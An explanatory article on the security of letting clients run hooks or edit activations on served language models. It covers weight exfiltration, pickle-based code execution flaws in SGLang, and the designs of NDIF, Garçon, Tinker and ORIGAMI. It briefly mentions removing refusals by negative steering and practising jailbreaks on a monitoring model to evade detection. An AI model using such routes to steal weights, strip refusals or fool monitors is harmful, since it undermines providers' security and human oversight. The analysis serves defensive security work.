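# Security Trade-offs of Letting Users Run Hooks or Edit Activations on Served Language Models

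## What are hooks and activation edits, and what kinds of access do servers offer?

A large language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Most people use such a model through a server. The provider runs the model and holds its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, while the client sends and receives text. Between input and output, the model computes many intermediate vectors, called activations, that the client normally never sees. Each activation belongs to one token at one point inside the network.

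Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, want to read and change activations. They usually do this with hooks. A hook is code that is attached to a point in the model and runs whenever the computation reaches that point. An activation edit is a change made to activations during inference, while the model is producing output. Neither raises much of a security question on a researcher's own machine, but both do on someone else's machine when other people's requests pass through the same copy of the model.

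Researchers use other people's machines mainly because the models are so large. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) estimate that running a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. They also reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Far stronger open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) already existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering barriers kept researchers from using them. That is plausible, but researchers may also simply prefer small, cheap models, and we can't tell which from a count of papers.

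### One token's path through the model

Take Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 32 layers, and the prompt "The truth is the". The model first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, its embedding. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. A layer makes two additions:

h ← h + Attention(h)
h ← h + MLP(h)

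(Both blocks rescale h before using it, which the formulas omit.) Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each token separately. It expands the token's 4,096 numbers into 14,336, called neurons, and then a matrix named `down_proj` reduces them to 4,096 again. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by an output matrix to get a score for each of roughly 128,000 possible next tokens. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

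A hook can copy out the vector at any of these steps or replace it, in which case all later layers compute on the replacement. How many such points a tool needs is partly a matter of preference. *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 published methods and finds that eight locations per layer cover them all, and that most methods work just after the MLP. interp-engine, the open-source engine behind the interpretability site Neuronpedia, has 34. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), the post that announced interp-engine, says that the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving engine, supports only the residual stream.

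Hooks cannot read some quantities, mainly attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Fast servers compute these scores in small tiles in on-chip memory and discard them immediately, so Blum and colleagues had to write a modified attention routine to extract them.

### Three neurons, edited with a plain hook

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate hooks with an edit that makes Llama-3.1-8B invert its answer. In ordinary PyTorch, the library in which most of this research happens, and with the model and its tokenizer already loaded, the edit comes to this:

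```python
point = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

def set_to_ten(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10

handle = point.register_forward_pre_hook(set_to_ten)
out = lm(**tokenizer("The truth is the", return_tensors="pt"))
handle.remove()
print(tokenizer.decode(out.logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

The first line selects the access point, the `down_proj` matrix of layer 16 (the seventeenth layer, since PyTorch counts from zero). The second line specifies three of the 14,336 neurons.

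The hook is the function `set_to_ten`, which PyTorch calls with the module and the module's inputs. It edits `args[0]`, an array indexed by prompt, token and neuron. The colon selects every prompt in the batch, `-1` selects the last token, and `neurons` selects the three columns. The hook sets the selected values to 10.

The next line attaches the function as a forward pre-hook, which runs just before the matrix multiplication, so the matrix multiplies the edited numbers. The model then runs, calling the hook once, and `remove()` detaches it. The last line prints the highest-scoring next token, which is "lie" with the edit and "truth" without it.

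This is thin evidence about how the model represents truth, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use it only to compare two ways of writing the same experiment. Two details of the code matter more to a provider than the result. The body of `set_to_ten` can be any Python, including code that opens files or network connections, and the colon applies the edit to every prompt in the batch, whoever sent it.

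### Reading, writing and conditional writing

Blum and colleagues sort methods by what they do to the model's state. A read copies a value out without changing the computation, a write replaces a value, and a conditional write makes an edit only if a test succeeds. Of the ten methods they chose to represent their survey, three read, four write and three write conditionally.

Tools that read activations include probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score, here for whether the model is making something up. An SAE is a trained network that re-expresses an activation as a few active features out of many. The most common way to edit activations is to add a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the output in a chosen direction.

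Their running example of a conditional write makes a model refuse, but only when a request looks like one it should refuse. For each token, the server takes the activation after the MLP in layer 12, h₁₂, and measures its cosine similarity to a stored condition vector c. If the similarity is above a threshold θ, the server adds a refusal vector r further on:

if cos(h₁₂, c) > θ, then h ← h + r at layers 15 to 23.

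In a conditional write, the test has to finish before the edit begins, within one forward pass (one run through all the layers). ORIGAMI's compiler rejects any conditional write whose test isn't in an earlier layer than the edit. A client who had to read in one request and write in another would need to run the prompt twice to get the same effect.

### How one loaded model serves many requests

A serving engine such as vLLM or SGLang loads one copy of the model and runs many clients' requests on it, an arrangement known as co-tenancy. With continuous batching, the engine forms a new batch at every forward pass. It puts tokens from new prompts and single tokens from answers in progress into one table, with a row for each token. It also stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

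Suppose one client sends a four-token prompt while two others are each waiting for their next token. The server's table of activations has one row per token, so a hook at layer 16 receives six rows. An instruction to edit "the last token" could then change another client's row. ORIGAMI addresses this by keeping one bit for each pair of request and application, which the application checks before it accesses a row.

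A second mismatch arises because engines record the forward pass as a CUDA graph, a sequence of GPU operations that they replay without the CPU launching each one. A Python hook runs on the CPU, so a replay skips it. To run the hook, the engine has to stop using the graph or at least split it into pieces.

### Six levels of access

Servers differ in how much of this they let clients do. The levels below run roughly from least to most access, but a level doesn't always include the ones before it. For example, a server could return gradients without accepting edits.

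The lowest level of access is text only, which is all OpenAI's strongest public model offers. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept that setting.

The next level of access is token probabilities, which are the model's probabilities for each token it produced and for the most likely alternatives. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none" as a reasoning setting, so token probabilities are available on those models when reasoning is switched off. The guide describes no way to read or edit activations on any of them. OpenAI advertises "mid-turn steering", but this means sending further instructions while the model works and doesn't involve steering vectors.

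All the examples of the third level, reading activations, are open-weight models. vLLM has been able to save activations since version 0.18.0 (Schmitt-Ulms, *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*). The operator chooses which layers to save when launching the engine. The engine then writes the activations for the prompt tokens, but not the answer tokens, to a file on the server and returns the file's path to the client. A remote client without access to the server's disk therefore gets only the path.

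Files are necessary because activations are large. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, four layers of an 8,000-token prompt take 268 MB, or about 33 kilobytes per token. The feature exists mostly to train small "draft" models that speed up generation. Current vLLM documentation also suggests it for offline analysis of model internals and for knowledge distillation, in which a second model is trained to imitate the first. The same output is therefore useful both to researchers and to anyone who wants to copy the model. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* describes a smaller hosted example, a public interface that returns SAE features and their activations.

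At the fourth level the client sends an edit as data and the provider's own code applies it. Neuronpedia's *Steering* documents a working service of this kind. The client names a model, a layer, a feature and a strength, or uploads a vector of its own as a list of numbers, and gets back both the ordinary and the steered output. There are three ways to apply a vector v of length one with strength s to an activation a:

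- Add it: a + s·v. This is the default.
- Keep the part of a that doesn't lie along v, and multiply the part that does by s.
- Cap it: if a reaches further than s along v, cut it back to s.

The service allows 240 steering requests an hour. The company Goodfire built a commercial counterpart, an interface based on SAE features, but a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* marks the interface as deprecated.

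Gradients are the fifth level. For each number in an activation, a gradient measures how fast a chosen output score would change if that number moved slightly. Computing it takes a backward pass through the network, which ordinary text generation never needs. The Python library nnsight returns gradients with respect to any internal value. According to its documentation, which includes a GPT-2 example, the same code runs on far larger models through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service for open-weight models. According to NDIF's *NNsight*, a key is free and the hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

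At the last level of access, clients submit code. In nnsight 0.8.4, released in November 2026, the client writes ordinary Python that operates on the model's internals and adds `remote=True` to send it to NDIF. NDIF's designers wrote in 2024 that it permits only whitelisted operations. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, fits this level more fully because it lets each researcher attach arbitrary code to a separate copy of the model.

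### What a provider protects, and from whom

A company with a closed model has to protect its weights first. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may want to keep them secret for business or safety reasons. A research service that hosts public weights doesn't need to keep them secret, but it still has to stop clients from altering the loaded copy, because that would change everyone else's answers. NDIF blocks direct access to parameters for this reason, even though its models are public.

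The second asset is other clients' data, which consists of their prompts and outputs and the activations and cache entries computed from them. This data is at risk wherever clients share a loaded model. ORIGAMI separates applications by giving each its own buffers, but Blum and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't enforce strict memory isolation and that a production system would need it.

Availability means that the server keeps answering at a tolerable speed. Activation access threatens availability even when users have no malicious intent, because activations share GPU memory with everything else on the card. Schmitt-Ulms lists running out of memory among the problems that vLLM's design had to avoid.

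The fourth asset is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. If adding a vector can make a model refuse, subtracting one might make it comply, and Neuronpedia accepts negative steering strengths. Refusals protect little when the model is open-weight, because anyone with the hardware can make the same edit on their own copy, but the provider of a closed model is responsible for its refusals.

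A provider has three kinds of party to worry about. An outside client has an account and can send whatever the interface accepts. A co-tenant is a client whose requests run on the same loaded copy of the model as the victim's. It need not be hostile, since a careless edit to the wrong rows does the same damage as a deliberate one. A hijacked trusted account is one that an attacker has taken over from an employee, an auditor or a research partner, gaining whatever deeper access that person had. Hijacked accounts matter even to a company that runs an engine only for its own staff and may have no outside clients.

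## Why do providers keep users' code off machines that hold the weights?

A hook runs inside the same operating-system process that runs the model, so it can do whatever that process can do. For a provider with secret weights, accepting hooks from clients is close to giving them a login on the machine that stores the weights.

### What a submitted hook can reach

Suppose a server accepted hooks and a client sent it `set_to_ten`, the function that sets three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to 10. The client's machine turns the function into bytes, and the server rebuilds it from them, a step called deserialisation. Some Python formats can run code during this step, so an attacker's code may run before the model starts.

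Next the server attaches the function and runs the model. `set_to_ten` uses only the module's inputs, but PyTorch also passes it the module, here the `down_proj` matrix with its roughly 59 million weights. A different hook could copy those weights. It could also reach the rest of the model, because Python lets a function read the variables of the functions that called it, and some of those variables refer to the whole network.

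The hook can also read other clients' data, which sits in the same activation table and KV cache. It can read the process's environment variables and files, where servers often keep the access tokens they use to fetch weights or write logs. It can send all of this elsewhere unless the provider has blocked outgoing connections. According to CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, such code execution in a serving engine can let an attacker take over the host, move to other machines, steal data or cause a denial of service.

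People can misuse weights without copying them. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the risk from employees who run their own scripts on machines that hold the weights. They could run the model without leaving a log or fine-tune it without anyone watching. They could also practise jailbreaks on a model that the company uses to monitor other work, then use the successful ones to avoid detection. An outside client's hook would have much the same access as an employee's script.

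### Why filtering the code is fragile

A provider would struggle to screen Python hooks for dangerous code before running them. Every Python object refers to its type, each type refers to its parent types, and the parents keep lists of the types derived from them. Code that can touch any object, even a number, can often follow these references to something that opens files or starts programs. Banning certain words from the source text doesn't help much, since code can assemble a name from pieces while it runs.

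A list of permitted functions is safer than a list of banned ones. But each permitted function must still be harmless with any arguments a client might choose, and numerical libraries such as PyTorch and NumPy include functions that read and write files. Python's developers once shipped a module, `rexec`, for running untrusted code, but disabled it in Python 2.3 because of security holes they saw no easy way to fix.

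A filter that checks a function after the server rebuilds it also can't stop code that runs during the rebuilding. This is one reason to have clients send a description of permitted operations, such as NNsight's intervention graph, instead of Python code.

### What containers and virtual machines add

Providers can also leave the code itself unrestricted but isolate it in a container or virtual machine. A container gives a process its own view of the files, the other processes and the network, but shares the host's operating-system kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, to break out. The hypervisor is generally a smaller target than a full kernel.

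Both measures can limit the damage by keeping a hostile hook away from other models on the same host and from any credentials stored outside the sandbox. But the process that runs the hook also computes with the weights, so the sandbox must contain them in readable form. Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't protect them from the hook either, because the server must decrypt them before it can compute anything. Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt memory so that other software on the machine, and even its administrator, can't read it. But the hook runs inside the protected area, so it can still read the weights.

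The provider could instead run the hook outside the process that holds the weights and send it only activations. Petals, a peer-to-peer service for open-weight models, works this way. The client receives the activations at some layer, changes them on its own machine and sends them back, and the servers continue from there. No client code runs on the machines that hold the weights, but every edit needs a round trip over the network in the middle of a forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared Petals with their own service, NDIF, over a link of about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment involved edits. Running the hook in a sandboxed process on the same machine would shorten the trip, but the server would still have to wait at every hook.

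### A terabyte in thirteen minutes

If a hook can read the weights, the provider's remaining defence is to stop them from leaving. Their size helps a little. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Goodfire's engineers used in Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*. At one byte per parameter, over a link of 10 gigabits per second:

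10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 TB

10¹² bytes × 8 = 8 × 10¹² bits

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

At one byte per parameter, copying the weights would take 13 minutes and 20 seconds. Two bytes would double that time, and half a byte would halve it. If the provider capped outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take a little over nine days, which gives someone a reasonable chance to notice.

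A text service can operate under such a cap, since 10 megabits per second is still about 300,000 tokens per second at roughly four bytes per token. The cap is too low for a service that returns activations. vLLM saves 268 MB of activations for one long Qwen3-8B prompt, which would take more than three and a half minutes to send. About 3,700 such prompts add up to 1 TB. A provider that returns activations in useful quantities therefore has to allow enough outgoing data to hide a copy of the weights.

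Restricting where the data can go doesn't fully solve this either. Even if the server can reply only to the requesting client, a hook can put weights into the reply and label them as activations. Redwood Research describes a similar difficulty inside AI companies, where researchers routinely produce very large files and a thief could take the weights out in fragments, one at a time.

### RAND's guidance

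The best-known public guidance on protecting model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, published by the US research organisation RAND. The report considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and defines five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

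Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with access controls, reduce the number of people who can access the weights, harden the interfaces to the model against weight theft, and use confidential computing. A hook interface that accepts arbitrary Python is close to the opposite of a hardened one, because users can submit anything the language can express.

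The advice is for companies with secret weights and has much less force for a research service that hosts public ones.

A follow-up report, RAND (2026), extends the framework from weights to the algorithms behind them. Hooks matter here too, because a user whose code runs inside the process can list the model's modules and learn its architecture. Redwood Research considers losing the architecture less serious than losing the weights, arguing that architectural changes account for only a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer. That claim is an impression rather than a measurement, and it would do little to reassure a company with an unusual architecture.

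### The SGLang case

In 2026, a flaw in the open-source serving engine SGLang let clients take control of the whole server through a small convenience feature unrelated to interpretability.

SGLang can accept a custom logit processor from the client. Logits are the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, and a logit processor is a function that changes them before the engine picks a token, which makes it very nearly a hook placed after the last layer. The client writes the function in Python and sends it as a string with the prompt. The example in SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* forces the model to produce a chosen token by setting every other token's score to minus infinity.

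To use the function, the server has to rebuild it. SGLang did this with dill, which extends Python's standard pickle format to handle functions as well. CERT/CC explains that a pickle holds both data and instructions for reconstructing an object, and that the receiving program executes those instructions. SGLang didn't check what it received before rebuilding it, so a malicious request could run code as the server unpacked it, even if the request contained no working logit processor. The sender didn't need to authenticate.

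Antiproof, the security group that found the flaw, reported it to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March 2026, but they didn't respond. CERT/CC disclosed it on 18 May in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). The flaw's record in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, is MITRE's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026). It includes a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The score is high because the attack works over a network, is easy to carry out and requires no account or user action. CISA listed no known exploitation at the time.

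SGLang's list of launch options describes the feature as "disabled by default for security". But the SGLang guide to two open-weight models, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, tells operators to switch it on if they want clients to be able to limit how long the model reasons. Antiproof found that the documentation also recommended the option for DeepSeek-R1.

The reasoning limit doesn't need client code. SGLang already includes the logit processor that enforces it, and the client's only real choice in the guide's example is the number of tokens, 512, so the request would have needed only the processor's name and that number.

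Accounts disagree about who is affected. CERT/CC places the flaw in SGLang's image and video generation component and says an attacker can exploit it only if the operator has enabled that component. Antiproof says that if the operator has switched on the option, anyone who can reach the server's generation endpoint can exploit the flaw. Antiproof is probably right, because SGLang's example of the feature uses Llama-3-8B, which handles only text. Anyone relying on CERT/CC's description could wrongly conclude that a text-only server is safe.

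OSV's *PYSEC-2026-535* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists versions 0.4.1.post7 to 0.5.12 as affected. (MITRE's record names only version "5.10", which matches no release in OSV's list and is presumably a typo for 0.5.10.) GitLab's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) listed no solution in mid-June, and Kodem's *CVE-2026-7304* still listed no fixed version in late July. Version 0.5.12 is only the last one that the databases mark as affected, so a server running a later version may still be vulnerable if the option is switched on.

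CERT/CC advises operators to keep SGLang away from untrusted networks. A company that runs the engine for its own staff can follow this advice, but a provider with outside clients can't, because those clients connect from untrusted networks. The provider therefore has to leave the option off.

Replacing dill with a safer format wouldn't fully fix the problem, since the feature exists to run functions that clients have written. A more secure design has the operator install the functions and lets clients choose among them. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* describes how vLLM does this. The engine loads each logit processor at startup, and a request can only activate it and pass it settings. SGLang has a similar option for hooks, in which the operator specifies the modules and the hook code when launching the server. Neither design lets clients invent new experiments, but both let the operator read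 every line of code that will run on the machines that hold the weights.

### More flaws of the same kind

SGLang has also had deserialisation flaws in channels meant only for messages between its own processes, unlike the logit processor, which was meant to carry code. In March 2026 CERT/CC described two of these flaws, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060. One was in the image and video system and the other in a component that spreads the work of encoding inputs over several machines. Both accepted pickled messages from anyone who could reach the right network port. Version 0.5.10 fixed them.

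A third flaw, CVE-2026-7301, was disclosed with the logit processor flaw and affects the scheduler of the image and video system. By default, SGLang accepts connections only from its own machine, which would make this flaw hard to reach. However, the documentation again led operators away from a safe default. Antiproof found that every serving example in the official installation guide makes the server listen on all its network interfaces.

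In July, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), about CVE-2026-14890. The flaw was in a backup system for models that spread their layers' components over many GPUs, and it had no patch at the time. The maintainers had begun moving to msgpack, a format better suited to plain data, but CERT/CC noted that pickle was still the default.

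These flaws all come from one project, so we can't infer from them how common such flaws are across serving engines. But they show that a server can end up running client code even if it isn't meant to accept any, so refusing hooks reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Garçon: arbitrary code for trusted colleagues

Anthropic's interpretability team chose to accept arbitrary code. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal server to which researchers send functions much like `set_to_ten`, using cloudpickle, another relative of pickle. The server runs one process per GPU, and every process executes each request, so a submitted function runs next to every part of the model.

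This freedom made some experiments practical. For example, a researcher can find the ten tokens that most strongly activate each neuron across millions of texts by sending a hook that keeps a running list on the server. Elhage and colleagues estimate that returning all the activations instead would be orders of magnitude slower. A hook can also compute a summary, such as the length of a vector, and return only that.

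Researchers using Anthropic's Garçon had full access to the model's weights. Garçon has a command that returns any of the model's parameters, and researchers could also download the weights directly from storage, so a sandbox around the hooks would not have kept the weights from them. The danger was that an attacker could hijack a researcher's account and get the same access. Anthropic may well have restricted this access since 2021.

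Sources disagree somewhat about whether Garçon's users shared servers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that arbitrary code makes sharing unsafe, so each user must have a separate copy of the model, which is expensive. Elhage and colleagues write that researchers usually launched their own servers, but the software stored each connection's recordings separately so that several people could use one server, and the team kept long-running servers for popular models. Storing recordings separately keeps colleagues from mixing up their results, but a malicious colleague's code could still read everyone's recordings because it runs in the same process.

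Giving each outside client a separate copy of the model would solve that problem but would not prevent weight theft, because each copy contains all the weights and a hook running in it can read them.

### Tinker: fixed calls and no client code

Thinking Machines, an AI company, took the opposite approach with Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Tinker trains a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The client has a short list of calls:

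- create a LoRA on the server;
- `forward_backward`, which runs the client's examples through the model and adds up the gradients for the LoRA;
- `optim_step`, which uses those gradients to update the LoRA;
- `sample`, which generates text;
- download the finished LoRA.

The client's program runs on the client's machine and determines which examples to send, how to reward the answers and when to stop. According to Thinking Machines, these calls are enough for most common post-training methods.

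Even a training objective that the client has invented needn't bring code onto the server. Call the objective L, the model's outputs y and the LoRA's weights θ. If L depends on θ only through the outputs, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂θ

The first factor depends only on the outputs and the objective, so a client that has the outputs can compute it anywhere. Only the second factor requires the model's weights. A hook is harder to separate from the model, because it changes values partway through the network and the later layers can't start until it has finished.

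Tinker's models are public, so its weights don't need this protection. Redwood Research, which had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports, is interested in what would happen if companies used the same design internally for secret models. The post's author guesses that 90% of the researchers who do fine-tuning at leading AI companies run scripts on machines with access to the weights, and thinks most of them could work through an interface like Tinker's instead. A researcher could still try to break into the server, or use the permitted calls to train the model for a harmful purpose without anyone noticing. The author expects defending the server to be far easier than policing everyone who has the weights, which seems right to me.

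The author names research on model internals as the main exception, because it needs finer access to the weights than Tinker's calls provide. In the comments, one reader considered whether hooks could be made safe enough to add. Interpretability mostly needs a small number of simple operations on activations. nnsight converts submitted hooks into an intervention graph before running them remotely, and its engineers had told the commenter that they saw little risk of malicious code because the permitted operations were so simple. The commenter also acknowledged that any such system has a far larger attack surface than one that accepts no code, and that a company might reasonably decide it isn't worth the risk.

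The reassurance is second-hand and comes from people who built the system, so it can't replace an independent security review. The SGLang case also shows that simple operations aren't always safe. Blocking all tokens but one is about as simple as a tensor operation gets, but the format used to send it was dangerous. Simple operations are low-risk only if the server receives them as plain data and never rebuilds Python objects from a client's bytes. Even then, each permitted operation adds code that an attacker can send unusual inputs to, and a malformed tensor can be enough to trigger a flaw.

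How much of this risk a provider should accept depends on what it could lose. An attacker who broke into NDIF through a hook might get computing time, credentials and other researchers' data, but the models are already public. At a company with a closed model, the attacker could also steal the weights, and fixing the flaw afterwards wouldn't undo the theft.

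## Can a restricted request format replace users' code?

For most activation edits, the client can send a description of the experiment instead of Python, and the provider's own code can carry it out. A more restricted format is easier to check but supports fewer experiments. Designers have made this trade-off in very different ways. NDIF, the best-known research service, started with a restricted format and has since moved back toward running real code.

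### The intervention graph

The most expressive of these formats is the intervention graph, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed for NDIF. It treats the model's own computation as a graph, C = (V, A, E). The variable nodes V hold values such as activations, and the apply nodes A are operations. In NNsight, each apply node is a PyTorch module, such as the `down_proj` matrix of an MLP. The edges E run from values to the operations that use them, and from operations to the values they produce.

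An intervention is a second, smaller graph with its own variable nodes V′ and apply nodes A′. Two kinds of edge join it to the model:

- A getter carries a value from the model to one of the client's operations, so it runs from V to A′.
- A setter carries a value from the client's graph back into one of the model's operations, so it runs from V′ to A.

The server runs both graphs together. The combined graph must not contain a cycle, because a value on a cycle would depend on itself and the server could never compute it. A client can't, for example, read layer 20 and write the result into layer 10, since layer 20's value depends on layer 10. Formally, for a getter from v to a′ and a setter from v′ to a, no path may lead from a to v or from v′ to a′.

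As a graph, the three-neuron edit of Llama-3.1-8B has five steps:

```
1  get    the input of layers[16].mlp.down_proj
2  slice  step 1: all prompts, last token, neurons 394, 5490, 8929
3  set    step 2 to 10
4  get    the output of the model
5  save   step 4
```

Step 1 is a getter, and step 3 ends in a setter that leads back into `down_proj`. The output in step 4 is downstream of the edit. If the rule about paths applied to all the getters and setters in an experiment together, it would forbid this experiment, so it presumably applies separately to each connected piece of the client's graph. Steps 1 to 3 are one piece, and steps 4 and 5 are another.

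NNsight builds the graph of operations from the user's Python code. Inside a `with` block, it overrides Python's basic operations so that each line adds nodes to the graph instead of computing anything. When the block ends, NNsight sends the graph to the server. The library covers 217 PyTorch tensor operations.

NDIF keeps one loaded copy of each model for all its users, and two rules are meant to keep users from interfering with one another. The server accepts only operations from an approved list, and it refuses direct access to the model's parameters. The server has to check the operations itself because a hostile user can alter their copy of NNsight and send any graph.

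The ban on parameter access costs researchers less than it might seem to, because they can imitate many changes to the weights by editing activations. Suppose a client wants to see what happens if it adds a matrix ΔW to the weights W of `down_proj`. For an input x,

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The model computes Wx, and the client's graph reads x, multiplies it by ΔW and adds the result to the output. The client gets the output it would get if the weights were W + ΔW, but W itself doesn't change, so other clients' answers aren't affected. In the worst case ΔW has as many entries as W, about 59 million. If ΔW is the product of a column and a row, the client sends only 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 numbers. Setting a single weight to zero is harder because the client has to know the weight's current value, which it can look up for an open-weight model but not for a closed one.

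The format doesn't seem to slow experiments down. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one prompt's run into another's to see which ones change the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B running locally, a batch of 32 examples took 0.335 seconds in NNsight and 0.332 to 0.352 seconds in three other libraries.

They also write that the list of permitted operations ensures complete separation between users' experiments. But their evaluation measures loading and running times, so this is a claim about the design that they didn't test by attacking it.

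The graph also makes control flow harder to write. A Python `if` runs while the client is still building the graph, before any activation exists. An experiment that branches on an activation's value, or loops until some value is small enough, therefore needs a special kind of node, whereas ordinary Python handles both without one.

### What NDIF runs now

Current versions of nnsight send code. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) submitted version 0.5.16 of the library. According to the automated summary of the changes, nnsight had been sending clients' functions as bytecode, the compiled form of Python, and would now send their source text. This lets a client with Python 3.10 use a server with Python 3.11. So the library had moved from graphs to code before that release.

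The same release added a function called `register`, which lets clients send entire modules of their own. Python's pickle formats normally store a function from a library as a name, and the receiver looks the name up in its own copy of the library. This fails if the function is in a file that exists only on the client's machine. `register` makes cloudpickle include the function's definition in the request.

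One security advantage of source text over bytecode is that people can read it, so a provider can log what each client ran and search the log after an incident. But the source still travels in a format based on cloudpickle, so the server has to guard against code that runs during deserialisation. The automated reviewer found no security issues in the release and gave it the highest confidence score, but it was assessing whether the changes to the client library were safe to merge. Its result is little evidence that a server can safely run what clients send.

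The best source on what happens on the server is the guide NDIF published with version 0.1.3 of its server software in November 2026. It describes the server as running "user-submitted intervention code", and two settings determine where that code runs.

One setting is authentication, which is off by default. A request's tags are labels that determine its permissions. Without authentication, the server trusts any request that doesn't specify tags and runs the client's code inside the process that holds the model. A request with an empty list of tags is apparently trusted less, but an attacker has no reason to send one. A trusted request can also make the server load a model whose repository contains Python code, which the server then runs, so an attacker could run code on the machine without writing an intervention.

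The other setting lets the operator choose a "sandboxed" version of the worker that holds the model, so that each untrusted request gets its own new process. The development setup, which runs each service in a separate container, turns this on, but the published container image and an installation from source don't.

NDIF describes its setup, even with the sandbox on, as "process separation, not a security boundary". A separate process has its own memory, so a crash or a stray variable in the client's code is less likely to damage the model. But unless the operator adds restrictions, the process usually has the same access to files and the network as the system account it runs under.

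These defaults are reasonable for the private servers NDIF intends them for. The guide's example command accepts connections only from the same machine, and the guide's instructions include setting up authentication before anyone else can reach the server.

The public NDIF service requires a key, so it presumably has authentication turned on. The server guide doesn't state whether a request with an ordinary free key counts as trusted, or whether the public service uses the sandboxed worker. It is therefore unknown what separates one researcher's code from another's on the service.

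The current role of the permitted list is also unclear. In January 2026, NDIF added a chapter on remote execution to its technical guide to nnsight, with a section headed "Python Module Whitelist". The whitelist presumably lists the libraries that submitted code may import. If so, it restricts clients much less than a list of operations would, because a client that can import PyTorch can also call its functions for reading and writing files. The server guide doesn't mention such a list, so it doesn't show where the server checks the list or whether it still does.

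The same technical guide describes how nnsight works with vLLM, which matters to companies that run their own engines. The client's library packs the intervention into the request's sampling parameters, the field that normally holds settings such as temperature. The vLLM worker that runs the model on the GPU unpacks the intervention and can run it during the forward pass, on the scores for the next token, and when the engine picks a token. If a layer's weights are spread over several GPUs, the worker on each GPU gathers the pieces of the activation, runs the same client code on the full activation, and splits the result again. One submitted function then runs in several processes, each of which holds part of the weights.

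Clients take on some risk as well. nnsight can run part of an experiment on the researcher's own machine, which avoids sending large activations through the service's storage. According to the summary of Fiotto-Kaufman's changes, the server sends a function to the client, which executes it and uploads the resulting values. A researcher who uses this feature has to trust the server not to send harmful code, and takes about the same risk as a server that runs users' code.

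This weakens an argument for offering the same kind of access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encouraged commercial providers to adopt their approach and said it was technically feasible to do so while keeping the weights secret. Their claim was plausible for a graph of permitted operations, but it doesn't carry over to software that runs clients' Python next to the weights or in a process that its own developers don't consider a security boundary. The reassurance that nnsight's engineers gave a commenter on Redwood Research's post about Tinker doesn't carry over either, because it relied on the permitted operations being simple. A provider that wanted to adopt the approach and keep its weights secret would have to return to the graph or build a much stronger sandbox.

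### ORIGAMI's apps

In ORIGAMI, a research prototype built on vLLM, the operator writes small programs called apps and compiles them into the engine before it starts serving. A client's request can only switch on an installed app.

An app has four properties: a primitive, a submodule, a set of layers and a condition. The primitive is a read, a write or a conditional write. The submodule and layers determine where in the model the app acts, and the condition determines when. The condition needn't depend on an activation. For example, some of the methods that Blum and colleagues surveyed act only on particular tokens, and another checks the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that selects which subnetworks process each token.

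With the variables renamed, their program for conditional refusal comes to this:

```python
refuse = SteerLogic(refusal_vector)
is_harmful = CosSim(condition_vector, threshold)

app = (m.write(refuse.run)
        .layer[15:23]
        .submodule("mlp.post")
        .cond(is_harmful.layer([12])
                        .submodule("mlp.post")))
```

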